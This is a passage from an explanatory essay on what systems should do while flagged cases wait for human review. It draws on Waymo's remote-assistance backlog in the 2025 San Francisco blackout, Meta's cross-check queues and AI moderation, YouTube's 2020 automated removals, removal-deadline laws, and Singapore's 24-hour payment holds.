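If reviewers take cases in order of priority, they may never reach those at the bottom of the queue, and the interim default then becomes the final decision. For example, a payment stays on hold, or a post stays up unchecked. The designer can keep every case moving by reserving some reviews each day for the oldest cases or by raising a case's priority as it ages, though urgent cases will then wait somewhat longer. Without either measure, the designer should choose the default for low-priority cases as if no review were coming.

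### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars usually crossed without help, but sometimes a car first sent a request to a remote assistant, a person who responds to such requests but does not drive the car, to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services, that a car waits until someone answers its request. The interim default was therefore to hold, apparently with no time limit.

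Waymo says 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the company noticed no particular problems. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

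According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first full account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer when they could not go on without outside help. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to move the rest. Not every stop was at a dark light, because Waymo also counted cars caught in general congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

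The wait for confirmation checks also affected people who had not asked for them. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), writing also for the city's police, fire and emergency departments, counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it.

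Those calls also show how waiting creates more work. According to the County Transportation Authority, Waymo said at a March 2026 hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline. A car waiting for an answer blocked the street, which led to a call to a company that was already behind.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo had an "operational management failure" because it could not handle so many cars needing help at once. The cars' software did not seem to him to have failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

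Before Waymo gave an explanation, Smith offered several guesses, including a loss of wireless communication. Another was that Waymo had no good system for sorting and assigning requests once there were more than its assistants could answer, which could make delays grow well beyond what the shortage of assistants alone would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one particular car before helping the rest. The order in which assistants answer requests then affects how many cars are stuck, and answering them in order of arrival could work poorly.

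Waymo's later account supports too many requests, rather than lost communication, as the explanation. It is unknown whether the way Waymo ordered requests made things worse. Outsiders cannot test this with the queue formula because the necessary figures are secret. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, but none of the seven companies a senator questioned would disclose how often their assistants step in.

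Koopman's advice is persuasive, but the right moment to stop is less obvious than it sounds. A rule that paused the service when the first traffic lights went dark would have prevented five hours of trips that mostly went well. A rule based on the number of unanswered requests would have paused it at about 5 p.m., nearly an hour before Waymo did. Even that might have been too late. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because cars without passengers still had to return through the same junctions. Firefighters had also found a Waymo blocking their way when they reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., although it may have stopped for another reason.

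A simpler criticism, which Waymo more or less makes of itself, is that its fleet outgrew its confirmation checks. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution when it was first putting its cars on the road, and they worked in smaller outages. As the fleet grew, so did the number of cars that a single outage could cause to request confirmation at the same moment. The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, which they don't in a power cut, so an average wait measured on ordinary days is a poor guide to the wait during one.

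### What Waymo and its regulators changed

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces requests. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, says that cars in a regional outage no longer need to contact an assistant at dark lights. Those cars now proceed by default instead of holding.

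Whether dropping the check was wise depends on how often the assistants used to refuse a crossing, which Waymo has not published. If they almost always told the car to go, the check prevented little harm. If they often refused, the cars will now make those crossings unsupervised in a blackout, when junctions are most dangerous. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging but do not show that dropping the check is safe, since an unknown share of them had an assistant's approval.

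The change also covers only one reason the cars stop. Stalled Waymo cars caused another large traffic jam during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, according to KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which approves driverless cars for use on the roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. It had been preparing them since 2024, so they are not simply a response to the outage. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of a request from local officials, direct their cars to leave an emergency area. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet.

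The 30-second limit applies to people calling the company. No such limit applies to a car waiting for its own assistant, which is where the December backlog began. The new reporting duty has a similar gap. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a reportable immobilisation as one in which the car has stopped in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of the December stops would not qualify, because those cars eventually drove on. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on all stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its reports as confidential and released the December figures as an exception.

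The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that the Commission's staff asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions. The staff found the reply responsive and in August approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco outage. The staff answered that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV. Neither agency's document examines why requests came in faster than the assistants could handle them.

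### Four remedies for a long queue

Adding a few reviewers greatly shortens the average review time when a team is near its limit. If 95 cases arrive each day, raising capacity from 100 to 105 cases a day halves the average time, from 4.8 hours to 2.4. Merging two half-size teams that each run at 95% of capacity also halves the average time, without any hiring, because one team no longer sits idle while the other has a queue. Neither measure helps much in a six-hour surge unless the extra people are already trained and on call.

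Hiring is also a weak answer to steady growth. Naito considers areas such as patent applications and court filings, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions cheap to produce. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the day when it exceeds their capacity by only 2.6 years:

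ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6

Cutting the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the time remaining, however long that is. The growth rates are assumptions, and Naito exempts places like hospitals, whose staff control how many cases they take on. The comparison is still useful for companies with AI agents, because the agents' requests for approval can increase much faster than the number of people answering them.

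Naito proposes fixing the reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week, and carrying over whatever they do not finish. This protects the quality of each review because nobody has to rush. But if more than 100 hours of work keeps arriving each week, the backlog grows without limit, so the institution must also cap the number of cases it admits to review.

An organisation that limits how many cases it admits for review has to decide which ones to turn away. If 105 cases arrive each day and the team admits 95, the software's default action becomes permanent for the other ten. The organisation should therefore turn away the cases where the default is most likely to be right or a mistake would matter least. Turning away every case that arrives after the queue is full is simpler, but then whether a case is reviewed depends on the time of day it arrives.

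Postponing less important work lets a team review urgent cases sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of work. Suppose that after the surge of 1,000 cases, the team puts aside 30 of its 80 ordinary cases each day. It clears the surge in 20 days instead of 50. By then it has put aside 600 cases, which take another 30 days, so the whole recovery still takes 50 days.

Pausing the activity that produces the flags is more effective, because it prevents review work instead of postponing it. When Waymo stops accepting passengers, the cancelled trips do not generate requests for help later. The people who wanted a taxi are worse off, but this harm is usually smaller than that of a blocked ambulance.

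**A default that changes with load.** The bank in the previous section should hold a payment for up to 23 hours if 1% of its flags are right. If its reviewers clear 100 cases a day in order of arrival, it should hold the payment when fewer than about 94 cases are ahead of it and send it otherwise. If 20% of flags are right, the limit is about 2,300 cases. The software can count the queue when it flags the payment instead of relying on last month's average. If the bank can't do anything about a payment after sending it, it can also remove the case from the queue, which shortens the wait for the others.

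A longer queue is sometimes a reason for suspension rather than release, as when a stolen account keeps sending scam messages. A system designed to be more lenient whenever it is busy will get that case wrong.

Attackers can exploit such a rule. If a bank releases payments once 94 cases are waiting, a fraudster can send 94 small suspicious payments and then the large one. The bank could keep the threshold secret, exclude large payments from the rule, or count multiple flags from related sources as one. Waymo's rule is harder to abuse this way because a rise in requests does not change the default by itself; the company has to mark a region as blacked out. The weakness is that somebody has to recognise the emergency first.

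A default that changes with load is probably the best remedy for short surges, provided someone has checked beforehand that the alternative default is acceptable. It is much less suitable when releasing even one harmful action would be a disaster. In that case the queue must stay short, and the only safe responses are to keep extra reviewers in reserve or to stop the work that generates the flags.

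### Assigning cases to reviewers with limited time

Researchers have also tried to improve how reviewers are chosen for each case. In a field called learning to defer, they train software to decide which cases to handle alone and which to pass to a person. Many early methods assumed a single expert with unlimited time. DeCCaF, a method that Jean Alves and colleagues published in 2024, assumes a team whose members have different strengths and can each review only a limited number of cases.

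It works in three steps. One model estimates the chance that a case is, for example, fraudulent. A second estimates how likely each reviewer is to get that case wrong, based on their past decisions. An optimiser then divides a whole batch of cases among the software and the reviewers to minimise the expected cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's limit.

Assigning cases as a batch can lead to fewer mistakes than giving each case in turn to the best available reviewer. Suppose Ann would get either of two cases wrong 5% of the time, while Ben would get the first wrong 10% of the time and the second 40%, and each has time for only one. If Ann takes the first case because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.45. Swapping the cases reduces it to 0.15. In tests on bank fraud data with simulated teams of nine analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of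 mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. Real analysts get tired and change their habits, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

DeCCaF does not model waiting time. It limits how many cases each reviewer gets per batch and treats a case as decided once it has a reviewer. A later method, published in 2025 by Cuong Nguyen and colleagues, controls the share of cases that goes to each person and to the software, but it does not model time either. Neither method can be used to decide whether a payment should be on hold in the meantime, and neither accounts for a backlog, such as when the best analyst already has three days of work.

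Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, by contrast, includes the queue. Their algorithm sends a post to review only if the mistake a review might prevent is serious enough to outweigh a penalty that rises with the number of similar posts already waiting. As the queue grows, the software decides more of the minor cases by itself. This amounts to a cap on admissions that tightens under load. They show mathematically that the algorithm performs close to the best possible policy under the model's assumptions.

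An organisation that already uses a method like DeCCaF could add the cost of waiting to each possible assignment. For the £2,000 payment with a 20% chance of fraud, suppose the best analyst catches five more frauds in every hundred than the next best. Since a missed fraud costs £1,400, choosing the best analyst saves £14 on average (20% × 5% × £1,400). Each extra day on hold costs £12, so the payment should go to the best analyst only if that adds less than about 28 hours to the wait.

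## Posts and accounts awaiting moderation

Platforms have more interim defaults available than banks because they can show a post to only some readers. The best choice depends a good deal on whether the post would harm its readers or other people.

### Five defaults for a flagged post

Suppose a witness uploads a video of an air strike on a market, a man uploads a sexual picture of his former girlfriend without her consent, and software flags both.

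If the platform leaves both posts up, the witness reaches viewers while the strike is still news. But this is the worst outcome for the woman in the picture, because viewers can save copies during the review that the platform cannot retrieve.

While a post awaits review, the platform could reduce its reach, usually by showing it to followers but no longer recommending it to strangers. The person who posted it keeps part of the audience, but may never learn of the restriction and so may never contest it. Reduced reach helps the target of a rumour that would otherwise spread across a country, but it does little for a woman whose former partner has posted a picture of her, since the former partner's followers probably include the friends and colleagues she least wants to see it.

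A warning screen covers a post until the reader chooses to open it. This works very well for the air strike video, because the people it might hurt are viewers who do not want to see bodies, and they can skip it while everyone else can still watch. It is nearly useless for the picture, because the woman has no say in who opens it.

If the platform hides a post behind a notice that it is under review, nobody new can see it, but a reviewer can still restore it with its comments and links. This is the mildest default that protects the woman. The witness would lose perhaps a day, in which the video may lose most of its value as news, and some readers would take the notice as a sign of guilt.

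Removing the picture protects her little more than hiding it, though a notice may prompt some people to search for copies. Removal harms the speaker more, because the post usually comes back only after an appeal and the platform may also penalise the account. Hiding is therefore a better interim default than removal for most posts.

Reducing a post's reach during review is often not the best option. Suppose a post would get 10,000 views during the review and has a 20% chance of being harmful. Each view does three units of harm if the post is harmful and one unit of good if it is not. On average, leaving the post up does 6,000 units of harm, and hiding it loses 8,000 units of good. Cutting its views by 80% still allows 1,200 units of harm and loses 6,400 units of good, for a total loss of 7,600. Reduced reach is better than both other options only if the views it removes are more harmful on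 balance than the ones that remain. If the removed views would have done 90% of the harm but only half of the good, the total loss falls to 4,600. That could be true of a medical hoax if the remaining viewers are the author's friends and know to ignore it, but not of a post that bullies a classmate.

A platform that flags an account is mainly trying to prevent future harm. It can leave the account alone, block one function such as sending messages, lock the account until the owner proves their identity, or suspend it. If a thief has taken over the account, a lock protects both the owner and the people who would receive the scam messages. A mistaken suspension does far more damage than the mistaken removal of one post, because the owner can lose years of photographs, contact with customers and access to other services that use the same login. Blocking only the function that the flag concerns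 prevents much of the harm with far less damage to the owner. On Facebook, a user who does not appeal a suspension within 180 days loses the account permanently.

### Two queues at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, normally takes a post down as soon as its software or a first reviewer judges that it breaks the rules. Since 2013 it has made exceptions through a programme called cross-check, which delays the removal of selected posts until someone has looked again. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to judge its moderation decisions, described the programme in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022.

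Cross-check had two queues. Posts stayed up in both of them, but the queues had different rules for posts that nobody reviewed.

| | List-based queue | Content-based queue |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Listed users, such as politicians, publishers and large advertisers | Any user whose post a ranking program scores highly enough |
| If nobody decides | The post stays up | Meta carries out the first judgment after two to four days, usually by removing the post |
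| Length of the wait | More than 5 days on average, 222 days at the longest | About four days at most |
| Reviewed posts found acceptable | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80% in February 2022, about 70% from March to May |

In the list-based queue, decisions took an average of about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 days for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. Meta's target for the first extra review was between 12 and 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was.

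The list-based process also favoured leaving posts up. A post could go through up to five rounds of review, but if any reviewer found it acceptable, the process ended and the post stayed up. Removal required at least three judgments against the post: the original one, one from a regional team, and one from a specialist team. If the two later teams each clear a harmful post by mistake 10% of the time, the process clears 19% of harmful posts. Some of the original judgments that were overturned may therefore have been right.

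Even so, the share of posts that reviewers clear varies too widely, from 30% to 90%, for one default. When reviewers clear 90% of posts, leaving posts up is the better default unless a view of a forbidden post does more than nine times as much harm as a view of an acceptable post does good. When they clear 30%, leaving posts up is better only if the harm is less than about 43% of the good. The Board recommended that Meta use trends in the overturn rate to decide how quickly and how severely to act during the wait.

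The content-based queue has a different problem, which is that the default removes posts after most of the harm is done. If a post collects half of its remaining views every six hours, as in the earlier example, it has had 99.6% of its views after two days. Removing it then protects almost nobody, yet an author who did nothing wrong still loses the post and may be penalized. Late removal does still help in some cases, such as when people keep finding an intimate picture through search.

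Probably fewer than 70% to 80% of the unreviewed posts were acceptable, because the ranking program prioritized posts partly by how likely they were to be mistakes. But the Board thought it highly likely that Meta was removing a significant number of acceptable posts this way. Regional teams had to review the listed users' posts before any others, so they had only leftover time for the queue where reviews had caught mistakes more consistently.

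The two queues held different posts from different people, so they were not an experiment. Meta also had business reasons for the arrangement. It told the Board that it generally cared more about preventing wrongful removals than about preventing views of forbidden posts, because of "the perception of censorship". In October 2021 the lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists, but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users.

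### The Neymar case

The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person on Facebook and Instagram without their consent. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that Meta's cross-check program had protected the post. It stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views, according to an internal Meta review quoted by the Guardian. Meta blamed the delay in removing it on a backlog.

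Leaving this post up was a bad default even if the first judgment was quite likely to be wrong. Hiding an acceptable post for a day would have slightly inconvenienced Neymar, but nobody could undo the harm to the person in the images. Cross-check protected accounts like his because wrongly removing a post is more embarrassing for Meta when the user has a large following. But his more than 100 million followers also increased the harm of each hour's delay. The Board could not see how such a post would not have been near the front of the queue if Meta had set any priorities.

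Meta eventually told the Board that it had removed the post but imposed no other penalty, although it would normally have disabled the account. So being on the list probably helped the account holder even after the wait was over.

### The Board's recommendations and Meta's replies

Three of the Board's 32 recommendations deal directly with the wait. Meta answered each of them.

Recommendation 16 asked Meta to decide faster and to have reviewers available in the relevant time zones. Meta accepted it in part. It promised time targets and plans for surges, but said it could not always have speakers of every language on duty.

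In recommendation 17, the Board asked Meta to stop delaying all action on posts that may be severe violations. During the review, Meta should remove these posts, hide them and put a notice in their place, or reduce their reach, depending on the likely harm. Meta accepted this in full and said that it already removed some "extremely high severity content" during the wait and made some other posts less visible. That is hard to reconcile with the Board's statement that posts in both queues remained fully accessible. Perhaps these measures were new, or so narrow that they rarely applied.

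Recommendation 18 was that Meta should not run the programme with a backlog, nor clear the backlog by selecting fewer posts for review. Meta accepted this as well and promised to eliminate the backlog in the list-based queue. It also said it would explore an automatic lapse for that queue when volumes rise suddenly, as it already had for the content-based one. Under such a lapse, the first judgment would take effect after a certain time without another review.

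A lapse would have prevented a 222-day wait. But volumes are likely to rise suddenly during elections, wars and disasters, when posts by journalists and officials matter most. In some periods, up to 90% of the first judgments on listed users were wrong. The Board had said that a shortage of reviewers should cause neither delayed enforcement nor mistaken deletions, and a lapse replaces the delays with mistaken deletions. Recommendation 17 proposes hiding the most serious posts immediately, which would do more for victims because a lapse comes after most people have seen the post.

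### What happened to the backlog

The backlog was gone by mid-2023, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, which relies on Meta's figures. For 90% of cases created in the first half of that year, the time to a decision and any resulting action fell by 96% compared with the previous six months. If the average had been five days, it would have fallen to less than five hours. The 96% figure excludes the other 10% of cases, which could include the slowest.

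Meta said in its report on the second half of 2024 that it had then removed another source of delay, a notification step that had often held up action against media organisations, businesses and creators. It planned to keep this step only for the most sensitive political accounts, such as those of national leaders. But it was also expanding cross-check to more users. It moved its regional experts to the final layer of review, and could no longer guarantee that reviewers at the earlier layer could consider context and exceptions. Meta still listed recommendation 16 as in progress.

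Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes that Meta invested in a system that sends some cases to several reviewers and follows the majority decision. This may reduce mistakes, but reviewing a post three times takes three times as much work.

Meta said at the end of 2025 that it had completed the recommendation to set defaults by overturn rates, after building a dashboard that includes those rates among other trends. It argued that past overturn rates alone should not determine enforcement, because they leave out exceptions to the rules. That is a fair objection to a mechanical formula, but Meta did not report changing any default because of the dashboard.

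Meta keeps banks of forbidden images and videos, and its software acts automatically against new posts that match them, so one wrong entry can lead to the removal of thousands of harmless posts. In a 2022 case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia, the Oversight Board found that 215 people had appealed such removals and 98% of them had won. Meta now pauses enforcement of an entry when it suddenly matches an unusual number of posts. In 2024 it expected staff to review the entry within 36 hours. If staff miss the deadline, Meta permanently stops enforcing that entry and the posts stay up.

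So an unanswered review leads to removal in one Meta system and to publication in another. This can make sense, because a sudden surge in matches is some evidence that an entry is catching a popular joke or a news picture. But a video of a massacre spreads in the same way, as copies of the Christchurch mosque shooting video did in 2019. Meta has published no exception for such videos, though it keeps the detailed guidance confidential. For a known atrocity, the software should keep hiding matches until someone has reviewed them.

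### Meta's move to AI moderation

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would try to make fewer wrongful removals. According to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%. Meta also acknowledges in the report that people saw more violent and graphic content on Facebook because of these changes.

In 2026 Meta began to replace many of its reviewers with AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that half of the company's content review was automated by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wants to automate more than 90% of review for some formats by the end of the year.

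If an AI system reviews a flagged post in seconds, it hardly matters whether the post is visible by default in the meantime. The default still matters for anyone who then wants a person to look at the case, and reports differ on whether they can get one. A Chinese summary of the Financial Times story, 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), says people usually decide appeals. A month later, Constantin wrote in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban was often through more AI. Both could be true if practice differs between posts and accounts. If an account owner's appeal never reaches a person, the suspension is in effect permanent, even though Meta describes it as open to review.

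Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that AI systems were removing acceptable posts, especially in languages other than English, and that users had more trouble than before getting these mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account of "skeleton teams" that had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more real violations, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

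Meta's averages and the employees' stories can both be true. Suppose that mistakes fall by 13%, the same share of people appeal, and the appeals team loses half its staff. Each remaining reviewer then has 74% more appeals to decide, so a wrongly punished user waits much longer even though the average user is better off. Meta's averages also don't show how the systems perform in each language. The employees' stories are credible evidence that something is wrong, but they don't show how often it happens.

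### YouTube without its reviewers in 2020

YouTube made a similar change in March 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and it let software remove more videos without human review. The company later explained that it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose to remove too much. Its transparency reports show the results for the first full quarter after the change.

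| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | more than 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals nearly doubled and reinstatements roughly quadrupled. Reinstated videos were still only about 1.4% of removals, but the software's error rate can't be calculated from that figure, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal and nobody knows how many of the others were mistaken. The figures do show that the extra removals included many mistakes, as YouTube had expected.

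YouTube made this default less harmful in three ways. It assigned extra staff to appeals, which shortened the wait. It generally didn't issue strikes, which can eventually close a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. It also left some unreviewed videos up but kept them out of search results and recommendations. Postponing strikes is especially sensible because they don't protect anyone during the review.

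YouTube also accepted more wrongful removals where it thought missed violations would do the most harm. Removals for violent extremism and child safety more than tripled. This is consistent with weighing the harm from each kind of mistake, but when software misclassifies documentation of atrocities as propaganda, much of the harm falls on human rights groups that use the videos as evidence. By September YouTube was giving more decisions back to people, and removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

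Facebook, by contrast, removed fewer posts about suicide and self-injury when fewer reviewers were at work, because it relied heavily on people to find and judge them. Removals fell from about 1.7 million in the first quarter to about 0.9 million in the second, though there is no reason to think that people had stopped posting such material.

### Laws that set a deadline for removal

Some laws leave platforms little choice about what to do with a post while review is pending. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, gives a platform 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person in it, or someone acting for them, requests removal. The Act covers AI-generated fakes as well as real pictures. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for these requests.

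The request must identify the image, include a signature and contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the person shown did not consent to publication. The requester does not have to prove any of this. A platform that fails to comply risks penalties from the Federal Trade Commission, but it is not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith. The Act provides no procedure for the person who posted the image to have it restored.

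These incentives can outweigh almost any doubt about a request. Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $5 in goodwill, and missing the deadline on a valid request costs $50,000. Under the cut-off formula, the platform should remove any image with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a valid case. If the regulator penalises only one missed deadline in a thousand, the expected cost of missing one falls to $50 and the cut-off rises to 9%, which is still low.

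For real intimate images, a low cut-off is right, as the Neymar case shows. But someone could use the same form against satire or a news photograph, and the platform might remove it because checking costs more than complying. American copyright law handles this problem better by letting someone who thinks a removal is mistaken send a counter-notice. The platform should then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant has gone to court. A similar right for people who post images would need an exception for victims, who should not have to sue to keep an intimate picture offline.

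India's deadlines are much shorter. Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, platforms have three hours to comply with a court order or government notice to remove unlawful material, down from 36. They have two hours to act on a person's complaint about intimate images or impersonation, down from 24. A platform that does not comply risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

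Few review teams can work that fast. Meta's shortest target for a first cross-check review was 12 hours. Even reports from its Trusted Partners, civil society groups with a special channel to the company, took a median of about 21 hours (0.87 days) in the second quarter of 2024. In the simple queue model from the previous section, a team that wants to finish 19 out of 20 cases within 48 hours must be able to handle 1.5 more cases a day than it receives. To finish the same share within two hours, it must be able to handle 36 more a day than it receives, and someone must work overnight.

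A platform with a two-hour limit will therefore usually remove a post first and review it later, if at all. Removing first is easier to defend for intimate images than for posts named in government notices. Each hour an intimate image stays up does more harm to the victim. But a government may want to suppress a post because it is timely, such as a report of police violence during a protest, and that post may lose the audience it needed if it is offline for even three hours.

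The European Union sets an even shorter limit for terrorist content, which platforms must remove within one hour of an order from a national authority. But they must keep the material for six months, so that they can restore it if a complaint or court challenge succeeds. Any law with a short removal deadline could copy this retention rule. Intimate images would need stricter storage, because a leak would repeat the original harm.

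### While a complaint is open in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, the main European law on how platforms moderate content, sets no general deadline for removing posts. It requires platforms to explain each restriction, including reduced reach, to the affected user when the restriction takes effect. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaints rules.

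The Act requires platforms to handle complaints promptly and carefully, and to reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint gives good enough grounds. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. If Meta used only AI to answer a European user's appeal, it would break this rule.

The Act does not say what should happen to a post while a complaint about it is pending. A complaint does not suspend a removal or force the platform to take down a reported post, so the platform's first decision normally stands until it answers. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, which should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 for very complex cases, but its decisions do not bind the platform. A post about an election could stay down until long after the vote without anyone missing a fixed deadline.

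Platforms must publish the median time they take to decide complaints and how many decisions they reverse. Those figures could show whether Meta's staff cuts have lengthened the wait, but not whether the complaints process is any good. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence, which would make even a quick review less useful.

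Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further on accounts in a July 2021 ruling on what Facebook's terms must provide. Facebook may remove a post before telling the user, provided that it tells them promptly afterwards, gives the reason and reconsiders after hearing their reply. Before it suspends an account, it generally has to tell the user and hear their reply. This distinction is a good one for platforms elsewhere too, because a suspension stops the person from posting anything during the review, not just the disputed post. If an account is sending scam messages every minute, the platform can block its messages and leave the rest of the account alone until the owner has replied.

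## Payments and refunds held for suspected fraud

A bank can release a wrongly held payment the next day, but it often can't recover one it should have stopped. In the UK, banks that had received scam payments returned only 16% of the value victims claimed, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the country's payments regulator. Holding is therefore the usual default for suspicious transfers.

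At that rate, a bank that sends £1,000 to a scammer loses £840 for good. If a day's delay costs an honest payer £5, a one-day hold is cheaper on average if more than about 0.6% of flags are right. The true cut-off is probably somewhat higher, because some victims take more than six months to report a scam, and a bank that discovered the fraud the next morning would have a better chance of recovering the money. But even if it recovered half, the cut-off would rise only to about 1%.

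A stricter password check can't replace the hold, because in most scams the account's real owner makes the payment. In Singapore this was true of 79% of cases in the first half of 2025, according to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The hold gives the customer time to start doubting the scammer's story, or the bank time to talk them out of the payment.

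### Singapore's 24-hour hold

Since 15 October 2025, seven major banks in Singapore have applied a common safeguard to personal accounts that hold at least S$50,000. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the bank adds each new online payment to the withdrawals from the past 24 hours. If the total is more than half the account's balance, the bank either holds that payment and every later online payment for 24 hours or rejects them.

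If a customer starts the day with S$80,000 and transfers S$30,000 in the morning, the transfer goes through. A transfer of S$15,000 in the afternoon would bring the total to 56% of the starting balance, so the bank stops it. If the customer then sends a friend S$20 for dinner, the bank stops that too. Regular standing payments and bills to recognised organisations are exempt, and cash withdrawals are unaffected.

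The bank notifies the customer immediately. A customer who realises they have been talking to a scammer can cancel the payment. If the customer does nothing, the bank sends it when the 24 hours are over. Customers who can't wait can verify the payment at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. If the bank rejects the payment instead of holding it, the customer has to verify it and then order it again.

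In effect, the customer is the reviewer. This design has no backlog, because a thousand customers can reconsider their payments as quickly as one. But the customer may be the person least able to see the fraud. Someone who has trusted a fake investment adviser for months may not change their mind in a day. A thief who has stolen a login may also see the warning first, because the bank sends it through the same channel used for the payment.

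Under a stronger measure in Singapore, the police can order banks to restrict the accounts of victims who refuse to believe they are being scammed. The police can restrict accounts for up to 30 days and extend the order up to five times, as an article published by Nanyang Technological University (2025) explains.

A fixed threshold is also easy to avoid. A thief can take just under half of a large account, or all of a S$49,000 account, without triggering the rule. The banks rely on their other fraud monitoring for such cases. They chose S$50,000 because a lower limit could cause too many false alerts, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025).

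### Customers' objections in Singapore

Two customers complained in letters to the Straits Times. Tan Peng Boon wanted the banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts at other banks, and Zhang Baoguang wrote that anti-fraud departments should do better and not hold up genuine transfers. Fintech News Singapore reports that Sylvia Lim, an opposition MP, also asked about exempting transfers to a customer's own accounts and to government agencies.

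The banks' association and Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority, answered the letters in their *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* (2025). They said a bank can't tell who owns an account at another institution, and that some scammers move money between a victim's own accounts before taking it.

Banks could solve the ownership problem by sharing account names, as British banks already do for most transfers. The other reason against an exemption is stronger, because a thief could use the exemption to move S$41,000 from the S$80,000 account to the victim's account at a second bank. If that account was otherwise empty, its balance would be below S$50,000, so the second bank's safeguard would not apply. The honest customer loses little by comparison, because the first bank keeps paying interest during the hold, so the banks seem to be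 right to oppose the exemption.

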